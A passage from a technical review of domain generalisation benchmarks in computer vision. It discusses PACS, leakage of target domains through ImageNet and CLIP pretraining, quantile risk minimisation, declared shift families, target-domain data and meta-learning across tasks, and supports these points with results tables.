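| RSC | −0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| SagNet | 0.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Fishr | 0.0 | −1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| IRM | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

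SWAD has the most convincing record. It averages weights to seek a flat minimum and does not look for an invariance between domains. Its earlier results came from its own designers, so the new runs are an independent reproduction. It beat ERM on all five datasets with both new networks, and its leads on PACS are several times the standard errors. Zhang and colleagues also found it ahead on each of the six NICO++ domains, by 1.6 points on average, but the two teams overlap, so this is not a separate confirmation.

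On these image benchmarks, the ranking of SWAD above ERM hardly depends on the target, with one exception. Zhang and colleagues also tested methods with a different mixture of domains for each class. SWAD led ERM by 1.4 points when they drew the mixtures at random, but trailed it by 1.0 when the main training domains of every class were absent from all the test data. EoA led in both cases.

The methods that look for invariance did less well. SagNet and Fishr lost their average leads over ERM in the new runs, and CORAL kept a clear lead only with the ResNet. The original leads may have been partly luck or adaptation to the old protocol, but Yu and colleagues changed the pretraining, the number of targets and the tuning at once, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. They also changed the range of penalties tried for MMD, whose training had been failing, and its DomainNet score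 rose from far below ERM's to the same level.

PACS has remained in use alongside the newer datasets. Wang, Bai and colleagues used it in 2026, as did Zaveri. Zaveri reports an interval for the difference between two selection procedures, which is more informative than an average alone, but the interval reflects variation across repeated searches, not across new domains.

The broadest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), does not include PACS. It compares ERM with eight methods for data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on six datasets and chose all settings with source validation data. The table shows mean accuracy over the held-out domains for ERM and three of the methods. EPIC-Kitchens has actions filmed in three kitchens, HAC has actions by humans, animals and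 cartoon figures, and HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of motor faults under four operating conditions.

| Data | ERM (%) | CMRF (%) | MOOSA (%) | MBCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.8 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.9 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| HUST Motor | 69.9 | 74.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Sentiment in video, audio and text | 65.6 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 62.3 |

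Dong and colleagues stress that no method is always best, and MBCD supports this, since it leads on EPIC-Kitchens but falls below ERM on motors and sentiment. They also describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which fits sentiment, where the best method leads by 1.0 points, but not motors, where it leads by 8.3. The comparison also unfairly favours the best method in each row, because that method is picked using the target scores.

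MOOSA beats ERM in every row, but Dong was also lead author on the paper that introduced it. CMRF, which adapts the search for flat minima to networks with several kinds of input, comes from a different group, so its results are an independent reproduction. It had a higher mean than ERM on motors, on sentiment and with all four combinations of signals on both action datasets, ten comparisons in all. Some of these leads are tiny, and the published tables give no error bars.

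The motor data also show that four domains can be enough to establish a difference. CMRF leads ERM by 5.2, 4.0, 7.4 and 3.6 points on the four motor domains. The mean lead is 5.0 points, with a standard error across domains of 0.9, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 7.8, subject to the same cautions about shared training data. The PACS comparison between ERM and the shape-biased method also used four domains, but its differences ranged from −1.4 to 5.1 points.

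## Whether the held-out domain is unseen after pretraining

Almost all the PACS scores in the previous sections come from networks that were pretrained on other images. Yu and colleagues point out that PACS is too small to train a modern network from scratch. Holding out the sketches leaves only 6,062 images for training, while a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights. When Li and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they started from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and later researchers did the same with larger networks to keep their results comparable.

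The three training domains are used only in the last stage of learning. The first stage, pretraining, uses 1.28 million ImageNet images or, for many recent networks, several hundred million captioned images from the web. If the pretraining data included sketches, a network tested on PACS sketches has already been trained on data from its target domain, even if none of those sketches came from PACS.

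### Photographs, drawings and captions

In supervised pretraining on ImageNet, a network learns to predict human-assigned class labels for images, nearly all of which are photographs. Its features therefore suit photographs best. When photographs are the PACS target domain, the network has already trained on about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, a user embeds phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a horse" and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training. If the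 pretraining data include a drawing captioned "sketch of a horse", CLIP has in effect been trained on a labelled example from the held-out sketch domain in PACS.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated how common such images are. They count an image as natural if it keeps fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and cartoons. They labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers on most of them. Using these classifiers, they estimated that renditions make up 1.2 per cent of ImageNet and 13.9 per cent of LAION-200M, a public collection of captioned web images with near-duplicates removed. Counting only images that the classifiers label with high confidence lowers the figures to 0.4 and 7.9 per cent. That is still about 5,000 renditions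 in ImageNet and about 16 million in LAION-200M, the latter some 4,000 times the number of sketches in PACS.

### Training only the last layer

Yu and colleagues tested how much of a PACS score comes from pretraining by comparing two ways of training a ResNet-50 on the source domains with ERM. They either froze the ImageNet features and trained only the final layer, which turns features into class predictions, or trained every layer (full fine-tuning). If the network with frozen features is at least as accurate on the target domain as the fully fine-tuned one, training on the source domains has not made the features more useful for the target.

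Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, report more recent results for a frozen ResNet-18 backbone pretrained on ImageNet, with a small trainable network on top. The table sets their ERM results beside results from the fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 of Cappio Borlino and colleagues. The last row gives the Fréchet inception distance between each PACS domain and ImageNet, as measured by Yu and colleagues. This distance measures how much the means and covariances of network features differ between two sets of images.

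| ERM from ImageNet weights (accuracy, %) | Year | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frozen | 2026 | 93.2 | 66.0 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-18, fully fine-tuned | 2021 | 95.8 | 77.3 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 78.5 |
| ResNet-50, frozen | 2024 | 97.7 | 71.8 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 67.3 |
| ResNet-50, fully fine-tuned | 2024 | 97.4 | 86.1 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 85.3 |
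| Distance from ImageNet | 2024 | 104 | 128 | 149 | 210 | |

With frozen features, accuracy falls for both networks as the held-out domain becomes less like ImageNet. On photographs, the frozen ResNet-50 does as well as the fully fine-tuned one, so the paintings, cartoons and sketches were needed only to train the final layer. On sketches, full fine-tuning adds 31 points, which must come from the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS, since the frozen and fine-tuned networks started from the same weights. With ImageNet weights, photographs are therefore hardly a held-out domain, while holding out sketches still tests whether the network can learn something from the other three domains.

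Yu and colleagues found the same pattern on Office-Home, where two of the four domains are ordinary photographs of objects. The frozen network averaged 67.9 per cent and the fully fine-tuned one 65.5. For four target domains close to ImageNet, accuracy rose as they froze more layers. They interpret this as information about the test domain leaking through the pretrained weights. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning can also distort features that were already good, which would explain why it sometimes does worse. Even then, the good features came from ImageNet.

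The frozen results also show that the choice of method may matter little compared with the choice of starting point. Behnam and Wang compared five methods on the frozen ResNet-18, with PACS averages from 61.4 to 64.3 per cent. The fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 scored 14 points above the best of them. Their own method, which tries to infer from the source data which kind of invariance to enforce, led ERM by 2.1 points, but they chose its penalty weight by accuracy on the target. When they fine-tuned the whole network with photographs as the target, their method scored 95.0 per cent and ERM scored 95.1. They did not report this check for the other three targets, where a difference would be easier to see.

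### Weights learned without labels

Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised weights for comparing methods. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from images without class labels, for instance by recognising two altered copies of one photograph as the same. On Office-Home with weights from one such procedure, MoCo-v2, freezing no longer helped. The frozen ResNet-50 scored 43.4 per cent and the fully fine-tuned one 57.3. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of less leakage. Changing the size or type of network while still pretraining with labels did not remove the benefit of freezing.

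Freezing would also lower the score if the features were simply worse, which weakens this evidence. With SimCLR, another self-supervised procedure, the frozen network scored 11.8 per cent and the fully fine-tuned one 34.2 per cent, so poor features could explain the result.

Comparing how methods rank with and without pretraining gives more direct evidence. DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for training from scratch, so Yu and colleagues ranked ten methods without pretraining and compared that ranking with those from pretrained weights. The rank correlation was 0.26 for supervised weights and about 0.6 for both kinds of self-supervised weights. With only ten methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level. The result favours self-supervised weights, but the difference could be due to chance.

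On PACS, pretraining without labels makes little difference to ERM when every layer is then fine-tuned. Accuracy is 84.1 per cent with a self-supervised ResNet-50 and 85.5 per cent with a supervised one. Self-supervised pretraining solves only part of the problem, because the network is still trained on over a million photographs, and the definition of domain generalisation excludes even unlabelled data from the target domain.

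### PACS scores from web-scale weights

Web-scale pretraining raises PACS scores much more. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with CLIP weights. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) uses the same architecture with weights from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on the 400 million images of LAION-400M. Both studies report only averages over the four PACS target domains. The ImageNet rows come from Yu and colleagues.

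| Initial weights | Training on PACS | Year | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels, ResNet-50 | ERM on three domains | 2024 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet without labels, ResNet-50 | ERM on three domains | 2024 | 84.1 |
| ImageNet without labels, ViT-B/16 | ERM on three domains | 2024 | 85.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | ERM on three domains | 2025 | 93.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | best listed method on three domains | 2025 | 97.0 |
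| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | none (zero-shot) | 2024 | 97.0 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | ERM on three domains | 2024 | 85.2 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | best listed method on three domains | 2024 | 97.2 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | all four domains | 2024 | 97.2 |

Without any training on PACS, the zero-shot network is only 0.2 points less accurate than a network trained on all four domains, including the target. Training it on the three source domains with ERM lowered its accuracy by almost 12 points, making its error rate about five times as high. The best method beat the zero-shot network by only 0.2 points, so with these weights a learner could ignore the source domains and lose almost no accuracy.

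ERM may do less harm than the 12-point loss suggests. Teterwak and colleagues used recommended hyperparameters without tuning them, and ERM scored 8.5 points higher than in their study in the results that Pan and colleagues list, although those networks started from different CLIP weights. Still, methods that stay close to the pretrained network do best in both studies. Pan and colleagues scored 96.4 per cent on PACS by updating about 1,500 of the network's 86 million weights. In Teterwak and colleagues' study, MIRO, which keeps the features similar to the pretrained ones, scored 96.4, while CORAL, which matches features across source domains, scored 83.2. On PACS, these comparisons largely measure how well each method preserves what the network learned in pretraining.

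### Removing drawings from the pretraining data

High zero-shot accuracy on sketches could mean that a network saw many sketches in pretraining, or that it learned from varied images to recognise objects in any style. Distinguishing these explanations requires training a network on web-scale data without sketches.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for renditions as a whole. They used their classifiers to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION-200M, then trained CLIP networks from scratch on different amounts and mixtures of the two. They tested the networks zero-shot on images from DomainNet, ObjectNet and several variants of ImageNet, after removing test images that belonged to the wrong group. Each network in the table below learned from 57 million images.

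| Pretraining data | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A network trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on a random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The missing renditions are a more likely cause of the loss than the ambiguous images, such as collages, that the filter also removed, because putting back renditions alone was enough to restore accuracy. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which gives some reason to expect it in larger collections too.

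This result also explains why, in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, CLIP still did well on renditions after they removed the LAION images that most resembled the test images. By the new count, at least 11 million renditions had remained in the training data. The earlier study had seemed to show that CLIP did not depend on having seen similar pictures. But a network can learn to recognise sketches from other sketches, so removing near-copies of the test images does not make the domain unseen.

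Mayilvahanan and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD stands for out-of-domain). The network trained on natural images alone scored 17.8 per cent on test sets with hundreds of classes, where random guessing would score below 1 per cent. However, the filter is imperfect, and some of that accuracy may come from renditions it missed.

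Removing all renditions at once is a harsher test than PACS, where a network tested on sketches can still learn from paintings and cartoons. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, came closer to the PACS design. They trained CLIP networks from scratch on captioned photographs, with or without other domains from DomainNet, while keeping the size of the training set similar. Accuracy on sketches was

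- 19.5 per cent with almost nothing but natural images;
- 30.1 per cent with clipart, infographics, paintings and quickdraw images added;
- 44.3 per cent with sketches of the tested classes added as well.

The other domains thus provided about 43 per cent of the improvement that came from including sketches. This is real domain generalisation, but more than half of the gap remains. Some domains helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy. On quickdraw, which consists of very rough drawings, training on all the other domains did not help. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of features shared with the other domains, so the network processes these drawings differently.

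Kempf and colleagues also found that training on some of the target domain can be worse than training on none of it. When the training data included sketches of some tested classes but not others, accuracy on the missing classes was 28.1 per cent, two percentage points lower than with no sketches, probably because the network learns that every sketch belongs to one of the classes it has seen sketched. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9 per cent. The effect of including sketches in pretraining therefore depends on what they depict.

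Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make an existing CLIP network forget DomainNet images. They trained it until a classifier could not distinguish its features for those images from its features for random noise, while also training it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. They trained a control network only on the captioned images.

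| Test images | Control (%) | After forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Mean of 33 other datasets | 49.7 | 45.5 |

Accuracy fell by 11.7 points on DomainNet sketches but by only 0.8 on a different set of sketches. The network apparently lost something specific to DomainNet while keeping most of its ability to recognise sketches. It also did worse on photographs and on unrelated datasets, so the procedure damages the network more generally. The resulting network is a poor substitute for one that has never seen a sketch, and the filtered training sets are much better evidence.

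### Images that pretraining represented badly

Teterwak and colleagues looked for target images that OpenCLIP had failed to learn. Before any training on source domains, they measured the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and that of its correct label, which they call the alignment score. They discarded images with very low scores, many of which were mislabelled, and images with very high scores, many of which contained the class name as text. They then divided the rest at a score of 0.21 and tested fine-tuned networks on each group.

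| Images | Zero-shot (%) | ERM (%) | Best method (%) | Trained on all domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, well aligned | 98.5 | 87.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| PACS, poorly aligned | 81.4 | 76.9 | 87.8 | 92.9 |
| Terra Incognita, well aligned | 36.8 | 42.0 | 63.5 | 93.4 |
| Terra Incognita, poorly aligned | 4.5 | 16.5 | 24.9 | 83.2 |

On well-aligned PACS images, no method beat the zero-shot network. On poorly aligned ones, the source domains did help, and the best method beat the zero-shot network by 6.4 points. It was still 5.1 points below the network trained on all domains, which leaves room for better methods.

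Poor alignment does not prove that an image's domain was absent from pretraining. Teterwak and colleagues make no claim about why an image is poorly aligned, and in most datasets alignment was lower when the object was small. Poorly aligned images are also harder for a network trained on the target domain, as the last column shows. But difficulty alone cannot account for the results, because across five datasets the best method trailed the network trained on all domains by 6 points on well-aligned images and by almost 19 on poorly aligned ones.

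### Solved, or replaced by another problem

One could conclude from these results that pretraining solves the problem by supplying the missing domains. Someone who needs to recognise sketches of dogs and guitars can now use a network that averages 97 per cent on PACS without training on it, and has little reason to care whether this counts as generalisation. Dwork and colleagues' result about groups of similar domains also supports this conclusion, because a web-scale collection covers far more groups than three PACS domains.

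The other conclusion is that pretraining replaces the original problem with one that has far more than three training domains, but nobody knows what they are. The target domain may be among them, so the benchmark still doesn't specify how the training and target domains are related.

The two conclusions can be distinguished by accuracy on a target that pretraining did not cover, which should hold up if pretraining produces a general ability to handle new domains. In the experiments of Mayilvahanan and colleagues it fell by more than half, and in those of Kempf and colleagues the other domains made up for less than half of the deficit. Results on Terra Incognita are similar, without any filtering. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on its camera-trap images was 33.2 per cent, and the best method raised this to 58.5, compared with 92.4 for a network trained on all the locations. These images are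 photographs, which LAION has in abundance, so the presence of photographs in a collection does not show that it covers a particular kind.

The evidence therefore supports the first conclusion for targets that pretraining covers, probably including PACS sketches, and the second for domain generalisation in general. The evidence for PACS itself is indirect, because the filtering experiments used zero-shot tests on other datasets. A direct test would be to pretrain one network with sketches and one without, train both on the PACS photographs, paintings and cartoons, and compare them on the PACS sketches.

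Without such a test, researchers would have to examine the pretraining data to see whether it covers a target domain. Even for the public LAION-200M dataset, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' classifiers left between 25 and 64 per cent of images as ambiguous, depending on how strict the classifiers were. If a dataset is private, only the organisation that owns it can examine it.

Measuring distance from the pretraining data has not worked well either. Teterwak and colleagues found that a target image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. Son and colleagues scored 33 datasets by how unfamiliar their images were relative to ImageNet, but the scores barely correlated (−0.10) with CLIP's accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Adding a score for unfamiliar class names strengthened the correlation to −0.76. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in new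 classes rather than new styles. The alignment score predicts accuracy much better than similarity between images, but calculating it requires the correct label of every target image, which the learner does not have.

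## What extra information gives the problem an answer

Pretrained weights add implicit information about the target domain. Researchers can also supply the missing information explicitly, by stating how domains arise or how they may differ, providing some data from the target domain, or training the learner on earlier problems of the same kind.

### Many domains drawn at random

One addition is the statement that source and target domains are independent draws from the same meta-distribution. This supplies the relation that PACS leaves out, but someone still has to choose a goal. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object that a predictor with a good average can fail on many domains, while the worst-case goal guards against domains that hardly ever occur. Their alternative, quantile risk minimisation, chooses a predictor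 f and a level t to

minimise t subject to Pr(R(f, P) ≤ t) ≥ α,

where the probability is over random draws of the domain P. The chosen predictor's risk is then at most t on a share α of domains. Setting α to 1 gives the worst-case goal, and setting it to 0.5 minimises the median risk. Someone who can accept poor results at one hospital in twenty would choose 0.95.

A predictor's risk is known only on the training domains. The practical version, EQRM, places a small bell curve over each of these risks, adds the curves together and reads the quantile from the combined curve. This curve extends beyond the largest observed risk, which allows for test domains where the risk is higher than in any training domain. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true quantile as the number of domains and the number of examples per domain grow.

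"Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization" tests EQRM on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera is a domain. There are 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives the average and quantiles of the loss across the test cameras, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean | 50% quantile | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
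| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 |

The EQRM settings 0.9 and 0.99 each did best at their own quantile, as the theory predicts. The settings 0.5 and 0.75 did not, and EQRM also beat ERM on the mean, which ERM is designed to minimise. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones and so do not come from the same meta-distribution.

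On a second dataset, with 44,930 training groups of molecules, ERM had the lowest mean risk, but EQRM with α = 0.99 cut the largest risk from 16.0 to 7.2. The comparison with IRM and DRO on this dataset is unusable because their printed quantiles are identical to those for iWildCam, apparently by mistake.

With three domains, α can no longer be read as a probability. There is a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that three random domains include none from a given predictor's worst tenth, and the estimated quantile then depends on the shape of the assumed curve. With 243 domains, about 24 fall in the worst tenth. Eastwood and colleagues accept that with few domains α still controls how cautious the predictor is, but "with a less precise interpretation". On PACS they report only average accuracy, 86.5 per cent for EQRM and 85.5 per cent for ERM, because four domains are too few to compare quantiles.

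The estimate can be far off on Colored MNIST. The simplest form of EQRM fits one normal curve to the risks, so the estimated quantile is their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. In the two-bit version, the colour rule has risks of 0.1 and 0.2 on the sources. For α = 0.9 the multiple is 1.28, and the estimate is 0.15 + 1.28 × 0.071 = 0.24. The digit rule's estimate is 0.25, so EQRM selects the colour rule, with an apparent 90 per cent chance that its risk will stay below 0.24. On the reversed target its risk is 0.9. Raising α above about 0.92 would select the digit rule. With so few domains, α, like the penalty weight in V-REx, just sets how heavily variation in risk counts against a rule, and the researcher again has to choose it without knowing the target.

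Eastwood and colleagues propose collecting data differently to give α its intended meaning. A team could pick 100 American hospitals at random, label data from each, train with the desired α and deploy the system at every hospital in the country. This would be expensive, and hospitals that share funders or suppliers are not fully independent. New hospitals might also differ from those in the original population.

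Some existing datasets are closer to this design than PACS. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in *WILDS* whose domains arise in real applications. For four of these, the table gives the total number of domains from *WILDS* and the numbers of source and target domains from Eastwood and colleagues and from *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024). The remaining domains are mostly for validation.

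| Dataset | What a domain is | All domains | Sources | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | a camera trap | 323 | 243 | 48 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecules with the same core structure | 120,084 | 44,930 | 43,793 |
| PovertyMap | a country | 23 | 14 | 5 |
| Camelyon17 | a hospital | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Camelyon17 is a realistic dataset, but it has only as many source domains as PACS. Its domains are hospitals, so a sixth hospital would still be an obvious next domain. Koh and colleagues place PACS among benchmarks that are useful for controlled studies but do not generally reflect the shifts likely to arise in practice. However, they included in WILDS only datasets on which the shift caused a large loss of performance, so WILDS does not measure how harmful a typical shift is.

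### A declared family of shifts

A researcher who cannot sample domains may still be able to say how they differ. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* assumes a function G(x, e) that turns an underlying image x into the version seen in domain e, without affecting its label. The worst-case goal is then to find the f that minimises the largest value, over all e, of the expected loss ℓ(f(G(x, e)), y). If the learner considers only predictors whose output G cannot change, the loss is the same in every domain and the maximum disappears. What remains is to

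minimise E[ℓ(f(x), y)] subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every e.

Anyone who has G and labelled images from one domain can estimate the loss and test the constraint on those images.

DomainBed's Rotated MNIST is the clearest case. It has six domains, at angles from 0 to 75 degrees in steps of 15. Suppose a researcher adds to the problem statement that every domain consists of ordinary digits turned by some angle between 0 and 75 degrees. The researcher can then take labelled digits at one angle, turn each through the whole range and record the classifier's lowest accuracy. This checks performance at every angle in the range, including angles such as 40 degrees for which no dataset exists.

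When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each angle of Rotated MNIST in turn, ERM scored between 98.9 and 99.1 per cent on the four middle angles, but 95.6 at 0 degrees and 96.7 at 75, which lie outside the range of the training angles. Someone who knew that the domains differed by rotation could have found this weakness by rotating the training images, and could have trained on the rotated copies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out such augmentation on the synthetic datasets because they already knew which features would generalise there. That keeps the comparison between methods fair, but it also withholds the information about how the domains differ that would make the learning problem well-defined.

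Specifying the family of transformations can also show that the problem has no good solution. If the family included 180-degree rotations, a 6 could become a 9. The constraint would then require the same output for both digits, so no accurate classifier could satisfy it.

A causal graph gives less detail than a transformation. It shows which variables influence which others, but not by how much. In the graph for rotated digits, the underlying digit and the domain both influence the observed image, and the domain does not influence the label. In the graph for Colored MNIST, the label also influences the image, because it helps determine the colour. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* uses these two graphs to separate covariate shift from concept shift. The second graph shows that colour may become unreliable, but not how widely its reliability could vary in new domains.

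A bound on the distance from the sources can supply that range. If the problem specifies that colour's reliability in the Colored MNIST target is within r percentage points of the 80 or 90 per cent in the sources, the colour rule's worst accuracy is 80 − r, against 75 for the digit rule. For the worst-case goal, the answer therefore depends on the choice of r. It is the colour rule when r is below 5 and the digit rule when r is above 5.

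Another possible bound is the assumption that every target is a mixture of the sources. Risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the source risks, so it never exceeds the largest of them. A learner can therefore solve this worst-case problem from source data alone by minimising the largest source risk. But no mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains pencil sketches, so this assumption would be false on PACS.

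Nobody has a formula for G for photographs and drawings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists this as one of the approach's main obstacles and notes that even a change in colour and contrast may be hard to express as an equation. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* therefore learns transformations from the training domains, and reports gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods on benchmarks that include PACS. A transformation learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons describes how those three styles differ, so using it for sketches requires the further assumption that sketches differ from them in similar ways.

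### Data from the target

Unlabelled images from the target can narrow the family of possible domains. The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows how. Let colour be right with probability c in the target, and suppose that the digit is still right 75 per cent of the time. Colour and digit then agree on a share

0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c

of the images, and the learner can measure this share without labels. If they agree on 67.5 per cent, c must be 0.85 and the learner should follow colour. If they agree on 30 per cent, c must be 0.1. The learner should then predict the opposite of what colour indicates, which is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 for the digit rule.

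This reasoning depends on the assumption about the digit, because colour and digit would also agree on 30 per cent of images if colour were still right 90 per cent of the time and the digit only 25 per cent. The learner no longer needs an assumption about how colour behaves in the target, but it does need the assumption that shape is stable.

Test-time adaptation applies this principle by adjusting the trained model to the unlabelled images it receives in use, either in batches or one at a time. A single image can show which features are present, as when a pencil sketch shows that colour is missing, but not how often colour and shape agree.

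Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz see promise in such methods, but the results on few-domain benchmarks are not encouraging. Eastwood and colleagues list figures for adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which summarises a batch of unlabelled test images and gives the summary to the classifier with each image. ARM scored 85.1 per cent on PACS and averaged 61.7 per cent over five datasets, while empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored 85.5 and 63.3. One possible reason is that the network must learn from the training domains how to use the summary, and three domains provide only three examples of how a summary relates to the best predictor.

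Labels remove the ambiguity that unlabelled images leave. In the example above, 20 labelled images would almost certainly distinguish the two explanations for 30 per cent agreement, because colour would give the correct label for about two of them under one explanation and about eighteen under the other. Comparing classifiers with similar accuracy requires more labels. Suppose only the first of two classifiers is right on 10 per cent of sketches, and only the second is right on another 5 per cent. The first is then 5 percentage points more accurate, and this lead would be twice its standard error with about 240 labelled sketches.

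Labelling a few hundred images from the target domain is far less work than assembling PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether such datasets are realistic, since the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to "collect a small labeled dataset of cartoons". They suggest medical images from different hospitals, or self-driving cars in different cities, as better problems. Li and colleagues had defended PACS on the grounds that drawings are scarce, but scarcity is less likely to prevent someone from labelling a few hundred drawings than from collecting a large training set.

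The problem is then no longer domain generalisation, because someone must know each target domain in advance and label new data for it. This is feasible for a company that installs a system at one hospital at a time, but not for a car that must handle unfamiliar weather immediately.

### Experience from other tasks

A learner that has seen how domains differ in earlier tasks may be able to guess how they will differ in a new one. *Meta Adaptive Task Sampling for Few-Domain Generalization* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls this setting few-domain generalisation. The learner receives several base tasks, each with its own source and target domains, and then a new task with one to three source domains. The classes in the new task may be entirely different from those in the base tasks.

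In each training episode on a base task, the learner takes a trial step that lowers its loss on the task's source domains, then measures its loss on the task's target domains. It updates the network to lower both losses, which favours features that remain useful after a shift. After these episodes, it trains the whole network on the new task's source domains.

Meta adaptive task sampling (MATS) samples base tasks in proportion to their similarity to the new task. The first part of the similarity score compares the average features of the two tasks' source domains, so two tasks about animals score as similar. The second part takes the difference in average features between the base task's target and source domains, and compares it with the differences between pairs of source domains in the new task. This second part supplies the missing relation between source and target domains by assuming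 that the new target will differ from its sources in roughly the way the sources differ from one another.

Shen and colleagues tested this on PACS and on a four-domain version of DomainNet. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. All three methods in it had access to the base tasks. MLDG trains in episodes without weighting the tasks by similarity.

| Source domains | PACS, ERM | PACS, MLDG | PACS, MATS | DomainNet, ERM | DomainNet, MLDG | DomainNet, MATS |
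|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 76.7 |
| 2 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| 3 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 81.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 88.2 |

MATS led in every row, but comparing shifts contributed little. Removing that part of the score lowered accuracy on PACS by 0.7 points with two sources and 0.6 with three. With one source, accuracy did not change, as expected, because there are no pairs of domains to compare.

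The benefit of the base tasks themselves is harder to judge. With two PACS sources and no base tasks, the baseline is 67.2 per cent in one published table and 75.4 in another, and the higher figure almost equals the MATS score. In the second table, the effect on accuracy also varied greatly between base tasks. With one PACS source, pretraining with ERM on DomainNet raised accuracy by 9.5 points, while VLCS added 0.6 and rotated digits added nothing. With three sources, DomainNet added 2.9 points, but VLCS lowered accuracy by 1.9 and rotated digits by 1.5.

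When PACS sketches are the target, DomainNet supplies labelled sketches of other objects and perhaps of the same ones. The gain may therefore have come from seeing the target's style, as with pretraining on web images, rather than from learning how domains tend to differ. A clearer test would remove every sketch from the base tasks. If there were still a gain, that would be evidence that experience of one kind of shift helps with another.

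### Synthetic domains

Because real domains are scarce, several researchers create artificial ones. Enomoto (2025), in *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, applies several transformations to the images of a single source domain and treats each transformed set as another domain. Three of the transformations imitate the styles in PACS. Style transfer produces paintings, a network called CartoonGAN produces cartoons, and edge detection produces sketches. A fourth, IPMix, is a general augmentation that mixes altered versions of an image while keeping its label. The table shows accuracy for ERM with a ResNet-50.

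| Training images | PACS (%) | VLCS (%) | Office-Home (%) | Terra Incognita (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 56.3 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 32.2 |
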